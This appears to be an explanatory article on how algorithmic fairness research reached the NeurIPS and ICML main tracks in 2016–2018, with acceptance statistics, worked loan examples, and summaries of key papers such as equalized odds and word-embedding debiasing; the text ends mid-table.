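# How fairness research entered the main tracks of NeurIPS and ICML, 2016–2018, and how alignment research compared

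## What did main-track acceptance mean, and where did fairness research stand before 2016?

Fairness research in machine learning studies how to define, measure and reduce unequal treatment of social groups or individuals by decision rules that computers learn from data. Banks use such rules to decide who gets a loan, and some American courts use them to estimate who will reoffend. Between 2016 and 2018 the subject moved from side meetings into the main programmes of the two largest machine learning conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, renamed NeurIPS in 2018) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In 2018 a fairness paper shared the best-paper award at ICML.

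Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, motivated partly by the prospect of more capable systems. Alignment papers also appeared in the main tracks in the same years, including work on learning a goal from people's judgements, but alignment became an accepted topic in its own right later than fairness did.

### How a paper got in

Main-track papers at each conference go through full review, appear in the proceedings and are presented as posters or talks. Workshops are one-day side meetings with their own organisers, lighter review and usually no formal proceedings.

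Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2017), who included the two programme chairs in charge, described one round of main-track selection in unusual detail in *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*. Authors submitted 2,425 anonymised papers. The organisers had recruited more than 3,000 reviewers and 100 area chairs, researchers who each handled 20 to 30 papers much as an associate editor does at a journal. Reviewers could bid for papers, and software combined the bids with a measure of how well each paper matched the reviewer's own work. Most papers went to six reviewers. The area chair picked one senior reviewer, and the software added two from an invited pool and three from a pool of volunteers, most of them PhD students.

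Reviewers scored technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity from 1 to 5. A 3 meant the top 30% of submissions and a poster, a 4 meant the top 3% and a talk, and a 5 meant the top 0.1% and an award. Reviewers scored generously, and nearly 60% of the scores were 3 or higher. The conference accepted 23% of the papers, so area chairs rejected many that reviewers had liked. Authors could read the reviews and reply before the decision, but scores changed afterwards in only about one review in ten. Area chairs then worked in pairs to decide on their combined papers and nominate one or two for a talk. The programme chairs chose the final 45 talks to show the range of the conference and to bring in "novel and thought provoking ideas". A talk therefore reflected their judgement about what the field should hear, as well as the reviewers' scores.

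Shah and colleagues found no systematic bias for or against any subject area in 2016. In 2015, however, 50 of the 78 reviewers who named reinforcement learning (training by reward, the field where much alignment work is done) as their main area were in a cluster with few links to other reviewers. Such clusters can add noise or bias to decisions.

The table gives the size of the main tracks. The figures for NIPS 2016 come from Shah and colleagues, those for NIPS 2017 from the opening slides of NIPS (2017), those for NeurIPS 2018 from the Signal Processing Society, those for ICML 2016 from an MIT page titled *Conference statistics*, and those for ICML 2017 and 2018 from the tracking site Paper Copilot.

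| Conference | Submitted | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2016 | 1,327 | 322 | 24.3% |
| NIPS 2016 | 2,425 | 568 | 23.4% |
| ICML 2017 | 1,676 | 434 | 25.9% |
| NIPS 2017 | 3,240 | 679 | 21.0% |
| ICML 2018 | 2,473 | 621 | 25.1% |
| NeurIPS 2018 | 4,854 | 1,010 | 20.8% |

The conferences have kept growing, and their acceptance rates have stayed about the same. ICML 2026 received 24,661 submissions, ten times as many as in 2018, and accepted 26.6% of them, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026).

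Most accepted papers at NIPS were presented as posters, which an author explains to passers-by in a large hall. In 2017 there were 527 posters, 112 "spotlights" (very short talks) and 40 full talks, and the programme chairs named three best papers. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2018 Venue Overview* lists all 621 accepted papers as talks, so a paper at ICML stood out by winning an award rather than by getting a talk.

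A paper also had to fit the conference's scope. ICML (2018) invited work "on all topics related to machine learning" and asked for significant novel results, whether theoretical or empirical. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2018) gave a long list of subject areas and warned that the organisers might reject a paper outside them without further review. The list included "Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency" under applications, but it did not include alignment or AI safety. Researchers would have had to submit an alignment paper under a subject such as reinforcement learning or preference learning.

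### What an acceptance was worth

Acceptance was a noisy signal. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisited an experiment they had run as programme chairs of NIPS 2014, in which two separate committees judged the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed on 43. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted, compared with a little under a quarter expected by chance. Because the sample was small, the true figure could lie between roughly 38% and 62%. Cortes and Lawrence also found no correlation between reviewers' quality scores and later citations among the papers accepted that year. A single accepted paper is therefore weak evidence that a field has embraced a topic, though a run of them over several years is stronger evidence.

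Careers still depended on the signal. Most sciences give the most weight to journal articles, but the Computing Research Association told American universities as early as 1999, in *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, that computer scientists prefer conferences. Its current advice, *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* by Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025), ranks strictly reviewed conferences equal to or above journals. Letters for hiring and tenure often cite a candidate's number of "top publications", according to *Do top conferences contain well cited papers or junk?* (2019), and Cortes and Lawrence saw the same count beginning to appear in performance reviews at companies. The tie to funding is harder to trace. Amato and colleagues mention growing competition for research money as background to their advice, and a panel that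 judges applicants by their record presumably considers the same publications.

A workshop paper added much less to that list. NeurIPS's *NIPS 2018 Call for Post-Conference Workshops* (2018) described workshops as "an informal forum". Researchers submitted proposals to run them, and each workshop's organisers coordinated its participants and content themselves. The difference in rank is clearest in ICML's rules, which did not count presentation at a workshop without proceedings as publication. Authors could therefore submit a paper they had presented at such a workshop at ICML or NIPS, but not one they had already published.

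### One loan decision

Most fairness papers of the period start from the same setting, which a bank's lending decisions can illustrate. The bank has *features* X for each applicant, such as income and postcode. A model learns to predict the *label* Y, the recorded outcome, where Y = 1 if the person repaid and Y = 0 if not. The model turns the features into a *score*, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and the bank approves everyone whose score reaches a *threshold*. An approval is written Ŷ = 1. The *protected attribute* A is a trait, such as race or sex, on which the decision should not discriminate. Here it has two values, a and b.

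Suppose the bank tries its rule on 100 past borrowers from each group, with these invented results:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| People who repay | 80 | 50 |
| Approvals among those who repay | 72 | 35 |
| Approvals among those who default | 4 | 5 |
| Base rate, P(Y = 1) | 80% | 50% |
| True positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1) | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 0) | 20% | 10% |
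| Approval rate, P(Ŷ = 1) | 76% | 40% |

The *base rate* is the share of a group with a positive label. The *true positive rate* is the share of repayers the bank approves, and the *false positive rate* is the share of defaulters it approves. So a person who would repay has a 90% chance of getting the loan in group a and a 70% chance in group b.

*Demographic parity*, also known as statistical parity, is the simplest fairness criterion. It requires the same approval rate in each group:

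P(Ŷ = 1 given A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 given A = b).

The bank misses demographic parity by 36 points. The criterion doesn't use the label, which is an advantage where past discrimination has distorted the recorded outcomes. But this also leads to the main objection, which is that a perfect predictor would violate the criterion by approving 80 people in group a and 50 in group b. If the bank raised group b to 76 approvals, at least 26 of those loans would go to people who default. A bank could also satisfy the criterion in bad faith by choosing the 40 best applicants in one group and 40 at random in the other. Equalized odds, the criterion in a 2016 NIPS paper, was a response to this kind of problem and compares error rates instead.

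An obvious remedy is to delete A from the data. Three lines show why that does not work:

1. Let Z be a feature, such as living in a certain district, with P(Z = 1 given A = a) = 0.9 and P(Z = 1 given A = b) = 0.2.
2. Let the bank approve exactly the people with Z = 1, so that Ŷ = Z and the rule makes no use of A.
3. Then the approval rates are 0.9 in group a and 0.2 in group b.

Training tends towards such a rule whenever the district helps predict repayment, even if nobody intends it. In real data, many features carry a little of the same information, and each looks harmless alone. Deleting A also leaves the bank unable to measure the gap. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021) point out in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* that fairness criteria need the protected attribute in the data, although collecting it may be illegal.

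### Disparate impact

American law had a name for this kind of harm long before computer scientists studied it. Disparate *treatment* means treating someone worse because of a trait such as race or sex. Disparate *impact* means that a seemingly neutral practice harms one group much more than others without a sufficient business reason, regardless of intent. The Supreme Court accepted the idea of disparate impact in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a case about a diploma requirement and aptitude tests that kept Black workers out of better jobs.

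In an employment disparate impact case, the plaintiff first shows a significant statistical disparity and the specific policy that causes it (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The employer can answer that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, and the plaintiff must then show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. In 1978, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*, under which they generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the loan example, group b's 40% approval rate is only 53% of the other group's 76%, so the bank fails and would have to approve 61 people in group b to pass.

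The rule applies to hiring, and lending has its own statutes, but researchers used it for many kinds of decisions. It gave them a numerical threshold. Demographic parity makes the same comparison but allows no difference between groups. Neither formula accounts for the business-purpose defence, so a practice can fail both and still be lawful.

That was the law when the fairness papers appeared, but it has since lost much of its federal backing. Knappenberger reported that in June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. In July, the Education Department dropped its own standard for schools, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

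### From data mining to a workshop

Lenders and Oloo (2024), in *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, reviewed 1,570 papers and described a field about 15 years old that had grown slowly at first. It started in data mining, a neighbouring discipline with its own conferences. In 2008 Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini published "Discrimination-aware Data Mining". They searched records of decisions for rules such as "applicants from this district without savings get a refusal", then added membership of a protected group to the conditions. A rule counted as discriminatory if this multiplied the share of refusals by more than a set limit. A year later Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders tried to correct the training data. They changed the labels of some borderline cases, from negative to positive in the disadvantaged group and from positive to negative in the other, until the positive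 rates matched. They then trained an ordinary classifier on the result.

Richard Zemel and four colleagues brought the subject to ICML in 2013 with "Learning Fair Representations". The paper built on "Fairness Through Awareness" (2012), a theoretical paper about treating similar people alike. Its method replaces each person's features with K weights, which express how close the person lies to each of K *prototypes*, typical points that the training process itself positions. Training minimises a weighted sum of three costs. One is the error in reconstructing the original features from the weights, and another is the error in predicting the label. The fairness cost is

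L = Σₖ |Mₖ(a) − Mₖ(b)|,

where Mₖ(a) is the average weight of group a on prototype k. Each prototype has its own prediction wₖ, and a person's score is the weighted average of these. The two groups' average scores therefore differ by Σₖ wₖ(Mₖ(a) − Mₖ(b)), which is zero when L is zero. This gives parity of average scores. It does not guarantee parity of decisions, since two groups with the same average can still have different shares of people above a threshold.

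A fairness paper had passed main-track review in 2013, but few others had. Michael Feldman, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues turned the four-fifths rule into a formal test in 2015 and published it at KDD, the main data-mining conference. They proved that a decision can have disparate impact only if the remaining features allow a good enough guess at the protected attribute, which makes the point about the district precise.

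Fairness research arrived at NIPS as a workshop. Hardt and Barocas, in *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, invited people to a one-day meeting in Montreal on 12 December 2014. They were responding to a White House review of big data, which had recommended more "technical expertise to stop discrimination". Their questions, listed in NeurIPS's record of the workshop, included how to keep accuracy high while eliminating discriminatory bias, and which formal fairness properties are meaningful. These questions made discrimination a constraint on an optimisation problem, a kind of problem main-track reviewers already knew how to judge.

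Cathy O'Neil, a former data scientist, attended the workshop and wrote about it in mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). She was surprised and pleased that it had happened. When she left her job in 2011 to study these questions, hardly anybody, as far as she knew, was thinking about them. The first data-mining papers on these questions were already three years old, which suggests that the two circles had little contact. Hanna Wallach, a Microsoft researcher, gave a talk at the workshop, as Microsoft's *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015) records. Three years after the workshop, she was one of the programme co-chairs of NIPS 2017, so someone who knew the subject well was helping to run the selection, though this isn't proof that it affected any single decision.

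The workshop ran again every year, at ICML in Lille in 2015, in New York in 2016, at KDD in Halifax in 2017 and at ICML in Stockholm in 2018. Benthall's *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018* describes the first FAT\* conference, a two-day meeting in New York in February 2018 that grew out of this workshop and several like it. Unlike the workshops, the conference had formal proceedings, PMLR's *Proceedings of the 1st Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency*, which gave fairness researchers their own place to publish besides the main tracks. Chouldechova and Roth gathered a group of experts that March to take stock of the field, and in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) they still called its fundamental science "nascent".

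## How much fairness work did the main tracks accept, and what did they honour?

Fairness papers made up about 1.5% of the NeurIPS main track in 2017 and 2018, and most fairness work at the conference still appeared in workshops. ICML accepted a similar share in 2018 but gave fairness papers two of its five best-paper and runner-up awards.

### Counting by title at NeurIPS

The longest series of counts comes from Ngo and Sakhaee (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022*, Stanford University's yearly survey of the field. They counted main-track papers with "fairness" or "bias" in the title and added papers accepted at fairness-related workshops. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) repeats the series and adds counts for 2022.

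| Year | Main track | Workshops | Total | Workshop share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | – | 2 | – |
| 2016 | – | – | 4 | – |
| 2017 | 10 | 24 | 34 | 71% |
| 2018 | 16 | 109 | 125 | 87% |
| 2019 | 36 | 78 | 114 | 68% |
| 2020 | 36 | 113 | 149 | 76% |
| 2021 | 50 | 118 | 168 | 70% |
| 2022 | 71 | 310 | 381 | 81% |

The series does not separate main-track papers from workshop papers for 2015 and 2016. The few papers it counts were probably in the main track, since the workshop founded in 2014 met elsewhere in both years. The four from 2016 made up at most 0.7% of the 568 papers accepted that year. The share was 1.5% in 2017 (10 of 679) and 1.6% in 2018 (16 of 1,010), so the number of fairness papers grew only slightly faster than the conference in 2018. The share rose more clearly in 2019, to 2.5%, when 36 of the 1,428 papers NeurIPS accepted had one of the two words in the title.

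The total number of fairness papers rose sharply from 2017 onward, as Ngo and Sakhaee describe, but 85 of the 91 papers added between 2017 and 2018 were workshop papers. Between 2017 and 2022, the main-track count rose sevenfold, while the workshop count rose almost thirteenfold. This doesn't fit well with Stanford HAI's observation that topics often move from workshops into the main track as they become mainstream.

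Papers are also counted differently in the two columns. A main-track paper counts only if its title has the right word, while a workshop paper counts because of the workshop that accepted it. One extra workshop can add dozens of papers in a year, which may partly explain the jumps in 2018 and 2022.

Title matching misses some fairness papers and includes some unrelated ones. It misses "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which became one of the best-known papers in the field. It also misses at least three papers from NIPS 2017: "Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning", "Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention" and "Fair Clustering Through Fairlets". In machine learning, "bias" can also mean the systematic error of an estimate, or the tendency of a training method to favour some solutions over others. A literal search would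 therefore include "Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks", a NeurIPS 2018 paper about training that has nothing to do with social groups.

These errors partly cancel, and correcting them would hardly raise fairness above a few per cent of the main track in these years. The workshop majority in 2018 is also too large for a few missed titles to reverse. So fairness research, like alignment research, appeared mostly in workshops while it was gaining acceptance, and a large workshop literature does not by itself show that the main track had rejected a topic.

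Ngo and Sakhaee counted privacy papers in much the same way, so the two topics can be roughly compared. Their figures imply 7 main-track papers with "privacy" in the title in 2018 and 13 in 2019, against 16 and 36 for fairness and bias. The true gap is probably smaller, because many privacy papers have "differentially private" in their titles instead.

### Fairness papers at ICML

ICML has no comparable series, but the titles in its proceedings show at least two fairness papers among 434 in 2017. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studied systems whose actions change the situations they face later. It required that an algorithm never prefer one action to another with a higher long-term reward. The best possible policy satisfies this rule, but a learner that must obey it from the start needs time exponential in the number of situations even to come close to that policy. A relaxed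 version of the rule allowed a much faster algorithm. The second paper, Kearns, Roth and Wu's *Meritocratic Fairness for Cross-Population Selection* (2017), considered how to choose people from groups whose skills are not directly comparable, such as singers and mathematicians. It measured each person by rank within their own group.

A year later, ICML accepted at least eleven fairness papers out of the 621 in PMLR's *Proceedings of the 35th International Conference on Machine Learning* (2018), or 1.8%, which is close to the NeurIPS figure. Only five of the eleven titles contain "fairness", even counting "unfairness", and none of the other six contains "bias", so the rule used for the NeurIPS series would have missed those six.

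Four of the eleven were about training fair models or protecting smaller subgroups, and two won awards. The other five show how far the subject had spread:

- "Blind Justice" dealt with the problem that fairness criteria need the protected attribute, which people may not want to reveal. It used cryptography so that a company could train a fair model, and a regulator could check it, while the attribute stayed encrypted.
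- "Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data" started from the fact that a bank knows the repayment record only of people it lent to. A rule that meets a criterion among past borrowers can still fail it among all applicants.
- "Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning" asked when a model that treats similar people alike in its training data will also do so for new people.
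- "Nonconvex Optimization for Regression with Fairness Constraints" moved from yes-or-no decisions to predicting a number.
- "Fair and Diverse DPP-based Data Summarization" was about picking a small, varied sample of a dataset in which each group is properly represented.

### The awards of 2018

The award committee chose from the "more than 600 accepted papers" mentioned in Synced's *ICML 2018 Announces Best Paper Awards* (2018). One of the two best papers was by Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, who asked whether fairness criteria help the groups they should protect once the effects of decisions have played out. ICML (2018) published the full list:

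| Award | Paper | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Best paper | "Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" | Fairness |
| Best paper | "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" | Adversarial examples |
| Runner-up | "Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization" | Fairness |
| Runner-up | "The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games" | Training several interacting models |
| Runner-up | "Near Optimal Frequent Directions for Sketching Dense and Sparse Matrices" | Compressing large matrices |
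| Test of time | "A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing" (2008) | Language processing |

Fairness papers won two of ICML's five awards for new papers, though they made up less than 2% of the papers accepted. If the committee had drawn five papers at random, the chance of getting two or more of the eleven on fairness would have been about 0.3%. Committees don't draw at random, and one small group's choices in a single year don't represent the whole field, but the awards do show that the committee considered some fairness papers to be among ICML's best work.

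The other best paper, by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, was about *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to make a model err. They examined nine recently published defences and found that seven relied on hiding the information an attacker needs to find such alterations. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Both best papers examined whether remedies proposed by other researchers worked under more realistic conditions. Adversarial examples are also part of the wider study of AI safety, so the committee was evidently open to work on how learned systems can go wrong.

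Outside ICML 2018, no fairness paper won a best-paper award at either conference between 2016 and 2018. The NIPS 2017 organisers did give the subject prominence, with a tutorial by Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt and an invited talk by Kate Crawford, "The Trouble with Bias".

### Stereotypes in word vectors

Two NIPS papers from before the awards show how broad "fairness" already was. Ngo and Sakhaee distinguish *allocative* harm, where a system unfairly hands out an opportunity or resource, from *representation* harm, where it reinforces stereotypes. The loan example is about allocation. *Man Is to Computer Programmer As Woman Is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) is about representation and involves no applicants or decisions.

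They studied *word embeddings*, which represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector, with similar vectors for words used in similar contexts. Differences between vectors also carry meaning, so subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". In an embedding trained on Google News articles, subtracting "man" from "computer programmer" and adding "woman" led to "homemaker". Search engines and many other programs can build on an embedding and inherit such associations.

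The remedy has three steps:

1. Find a gender direction. The researchers took ten pairs such as "she" and "he", computed the difference within each pair, and extracted the direction g that the differences had most in common. A word's component along g, written w·g, measures how far it leans towards one gender.
2. *Neutralise* the words that should have no gender. A word like "nurse" loses its component along g: w becomes w − (w·g)g, rescaled to length 1. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "grandmother", keep theirs. The researchers listed 218 of these by hand and trained a classifier to extend the list to the whole vocabulary.
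3. *Equalise* pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". Let ν be the average of the two vectors with its gender component removed. The pair then becomes ν + cg and ν − cg, where c is chosen to give both vectors length 1.

After this, a neutral word such as "babysitter" is equally close to both members of a pair such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". Its similarities to them are w·ν + c(w·g) and w·ν − c(w·g), which both equal w·ν because w·g is zero.

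To test the method, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 analogies of the form "he is to x as she is to y" and showed them to ten crowd workers. A majority saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies from the original embedding and in 6% after the change. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on standard tests of embedding quality barely changed.

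The method removes less bias than these results suggest. In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original embedding and clustered their debiased vectors into two groups. The groups matched the original gender lean for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. "Nurse" no longer leaned towards "she", but it was still close to other stereotypically female words. Ngo and Sakhaee add that researchers have found no reliable link between bias measured inside an embedding and bias in the applications that use it. The paper's lasting contribution was probably its measurement of bias, which gave a large, mathematically minded audience a vivid example they could reproduce.

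### Counterfactual fairness

The second paper, "Counterfactual Fairness" by Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva, appeared at NIPS 2017. A decision is fair in its sense if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. To make this precise, the definition needs a causal model, which sets out how the protected attribute A and unobserved background factors U produce the features X. A predictor is *counterfactually fair* if, for every outcome y and every other group a′,

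P(Ŷ(A←a) = y given X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y given X = x, A = a).

Here Ŷ(A←a′) is the prediction the person would have received if A had been a′. Computing it means inferring U from what is known about the person, setting A to a′, working out the features that would result, and running the predictor on those features.

Counterfactual fairness is more demanding than changing one feature in a model and checking the output, as the bank does with "age" in Ngo and Sakhaee's illustration of counterfactual analysis. If a bank lends only to people in a certain district, changing an applicant's recorded group would not change its decision. But if group membership affects where people live, a rejected applicant from group b might well have lived in the district had they belonged to group a. They would then have got the loan, so the rule is not counterfactually fair.

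A simple way to pass is to predict only from things that A does not influence. In a law school admissions example, Kusner and colleagues assumed that race and sex affect test scores and grades but not a student's underlying knowledge. They estimated this knowledge and predicted first-year grades from it alone. The typical prediction error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the features.

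The main difficulty is choosing the causal model. Nobody observes what would have happened to the same person in another group, and models that fit the same data can imply different outcomes. Whether a predictor is fair can therefore depend on an assumption that cannot be checked against the data. The same four researchers addressed this problem at the same conference in "When Worlds Collide", which presents a way to find predictors that are approximately fair under several causal models at once.

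### Since 2018

The later AI Index reports use a different method, a keyword search across six conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and two devoted to AI ethics. Their figures don't continue the NeurIPS series. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives 57 papers on fairness and bias in 2019, 212 in 2023 and 408 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 462 for 2025.

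Security and safety was the larger category throughout, growing from 162 papers in 2019 to 641 in 2025. It includes work on security against attacks, so it can't be used as a count of alignment papers. Fairness, safety and the other topics that Stanford HAI groups under "responsible AI" made up about 8% of accepted papers at both NeurIPS and ICML in 2025.

Test-of-time awards usually go to papers about ten years old. ICML gave its 2023 award to "Learning Fair Representations", a 2013 paper that described people by their closeness to a set of prototypes. More recent awards went to papers on other topics. In 2025 NeurIPS honoured a method for detecting objects in images, and in 2026 ICML chose "Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning".

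Most fairness papers of 2016 to 2018 are still too recent for a ten-year test-of-time award. The ICML 2018 papers will be ten years old in 2028. Papers from NIPS 2016 are eligible this year, and they include two strong candidates. The March 2026 edition of Paper Digest, a ranking site, placed the paper by Hardt and colleagues fifth and the one by Bolukbasi and colleagues seventh among the most influential papers of that conference. NeurIPS does not appear to have named a winner as of 5 December 2026, and its workshops are scheduled for 11 to 13 December (NeurIPS, 2026).

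## What did the 2016 equality-of-opportunity paper propose, and what are its limits?

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" proposed two fairness criteria based on error rates and a way to make almost any trained model meet them by adjusting its outputs. Moritz Hardt of Google, Eric Price of the University of Texas and Nathan Srebro of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago published it at NIPS 2016. Price did part of the work at OpenAI, which was also publishing alignment research in these years. The method became a standard baseline, but it can equalise error rates by making decisions worse for one group without helping the other.

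### Two objections and two criteria

Hardt and colleagues started from the two objections to demographic parity described earlier, both of which go back to "Fairness Through Awareness" (2012): it allows random choices in one group, and it rules out the perfect predictor. They pointed out that the random choices can happen without bad faith. If a bank has little data on a group, it can't tell good applicants from bad ones, and equal approval rates hide the problem.

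Their main alternative, *equalized odds*, requires the prediction to be independent of the protected attribute once the label is known:

P(Ŷ = 1 given A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 given A = b, Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0.

The equation for y = 1 requires equal true positive rates across groups, and the equation for y = 0 requires equal false positive rates. Approval rates can still differ if one group repays more often.

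*Equality of opportunity* requires only the equation for y = 1 to hold. People who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in every group, but there is no condition on people who would default. This weaker requirement usually costs the bank less. The bank in the earlier loan example fails both criteria because it approves 90% of repayers in group a and only 70% in group b.

A perfect predictor meets both criteria, and they become easier to meet as a model gets more accurate. Hardt and colleagues therefore described equalized odds as "fully aligned with the central goal of supervised machine learning". But theorists proved in the same year that it conflicts with calibration, another common requirement.

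### Adjusting the outputs

A bank may have bought its model from another company, or may not want to change a complicated training process. Hardt and colleagues therefore left the model as it was and built a *derived predictor* on top of it, a rule that uses only the model's output and the applicant's group, sometimes with a weighted coin toss. The bank needs past data on how outputs, groups and outcomes are related, but only to design the rule.

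If the model's output is a plain yes or no, the rule has two settings for each group. Let p be the probability of keeping a yes, and q the probability of turning a no into a yes. The group's new rates are

new true positive rate = p × TPR + q × (1 − TPR),

new false positive rate = p × FPR + q × (1 − FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the model's original rates in that group.

Each choice of p and q gives a point on a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. At the four extremes, the bank can approve nobody, which gives the point (0, 0), approve everybody, which gives (1, 1), keep all the model's decisions, or reverse them all. Every other choice is a weighted average of these four, so the achievable points fill the four-sided region with those corners. The region is large if the model predicts well for a group, and shrinks to the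 straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) if it predicts no better than chance.

Under equalized odds, both groups must be at the same point, which has to lie where their regions overlap. The bank looks for the point in the overlap with the lowest expected cost,

c₁ × P(Y = 0) × FPR + c₂ × P(Y = 1) × (1 − TPR),

where c₁ is the cost of lending to a defaulter and c₂ the cost of refusing a repayer. The cost and the two equal-rate conditions are all linear in the four settings, p and q for each group. The bank therefore has to solve a *linear programme* with four variables and two equations, which is easy for standard software. For equality of opportunity it drops the equation for false positives, and the two groups' points need only be at the same height.

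### A worked example

Suppose a model has true and false positive rates of 0.8 and 0.2 in group 1, and 0.6 and 0.2 in group 2. Half the people in each group repay, and the two kinds of error cost the same. Group 2's region lies entirely inside group 1's, and the best shared point is the one group 2 already has. The bank leaves group 2 alone and adjusts group 1 to match:

0.8p + 0.2q = 0.6

0.2p + 0.8q = 0.2

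Adding the equations gives p + q = 0.8, and subtracting them gives p − q = 0.667, so p = 0.733 and q = 0.067. In group 1, the bank keeps each approval with probability 0.733 and turns each refusal into an approval with probability 0.067.

In an example with 100 people in group 1, 50 would repay. The bank used to approve 40 of these repayers and now approves 30 on average, while it still approves 10 of the 50 who would default. Its share of correct decisions for the group falls from 80% to 70%. Group 2 gains nothing, since the bank still approves 30 of its 50 repayers.

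Sometimes the bank has to change its decisions in both groups. In the earlier loan example, the true positive and false positive rates were 0.9 and 0.2 in group a and 0.7 and 0.1 in group b, and neither group can reach the other's pair of rates. If both kinds of error count equally, the best rates that both groups can reach are 0.72 and 0.16. The bank reaches them by cancelling a fifth of its approvals in group a and approving 6.7% of the people it had refused in group b. With 100 people in each group, it approves about 14 fewer people who would repay in group a and one more in group b. Its wrong decisions rise from 32 to about 48 out of 200.

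Hardt and colleagues saw this cost as an incentive to improve predictions. The group with the least accurate predictions limits the overlap, so a bank has to predict better for that group to recover its profits. In the first example, suppose the bank gathers data that raise group 2's true positive rate to 0.8. It can then approve 40 repayers in each group, and its correct decisions rise from 70% to 80% in both. Without the constraint, better data on group 2 would improve only the decisions about group 2, and the bank might not collect them if the group is small. In their view, the criterion moves the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision maker, who can reduce it. They recommended investing in better features and more data first, and using post-processing only when that is no longer an option.

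The bank does have an incentive to improve its data, but ten repayers in group 1 also lose their loans, and they have no way to improve that data. Better data may also cost the bank more than the business it is losing.

Equality of opportunity gives the bank more choice about which group's decisions to change. In the first example, it could keep 75% of its approvals in group 1 and leave its refusals unchanged, which lowers the true positive rate to 0.6 and the false positive rate to 0.15. It could also approve half of the people it had refused in group 2, which raises the true positive rate to 0.8 and the false positive rate to 0.6. Lowering group 1's rate is slightly cheaper if refusing a repayer costs the same as lending to a defaulter. Raising group 2's rate becomes cheaper once refusing a repayer costs more than 1.125 times as much. The bank can therefore meet the same criterion by approving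 fewer loans in one group or more in the other, depending on its costs.

### Using scores

Most lenders have a score for each applicant, which contains more information than a yes or no. Each threshold on the score gives a true positive rate and a false positive rate, and plotting these pairs for all thresholds gives the score's *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic). Hardt and colleagues drew one curve for each group. A higher curve means the score separates that group's repayers from its defaulters more accurately.

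If the groups' curves cross at a useful point, the bank can reach it with one threshold per group. Usually they don't, and the bank has to randomise between two thresholds in at least one group. It approves people above the upper threshold, refuses people below the lower one, and approves those in between with a fixed probability. This lets the bank reach any point between a group's curve and the diagonal. The upper edge of the area shared by all groups follows whichever curve is lowest at each false positive rate, and the bank uses a simple numerical search to find the point on that edge with the lowest expected loss. For equality of opportunity, the bank only needs points with the same true positive rate on each curve, so one fixed threshold per group is enough.

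Hardt and colleagues also proved that this method is optimal when the score is the true probability of repayment given the person's features and group. In that case, no equalized-odds rule has a lower expected loss than the best one derived from the score, even if it uses all the features. Among people with the same group and score, the features contain no further information about repayment. One can therefore imitate any equalized-odds rule, with the same error rates, by replacing each person's features with those of a random person who has the same group and score.

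Real scores are estimates of the ideal score, so the proof includes an error bound. For losses between 0 and 1, the derived rule's loss exceeds that of the best fair rule by at most 2√2 × d. The distance d is the largest difference between the actual and ideal scores in the share of people above a threshold, taken over all thresholds, groups and outcomes.

### The credit-score study

To see what the criteria would cost a lender, Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk credit scores from 2003. They treated these as FICO scores, which American lenders commonly use. The data came from a Federal Reserve report to Congress and covered four groups: Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and Black. A person counted as in default if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account within the next 18 to 24 months.

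Their imaginary lender makes money on borrowers whose chance of default is below 18%, so lending to a defaulter costs about 4.6 times as much as refusing a repayer. They compared five rules:

| Rule | How it sets thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
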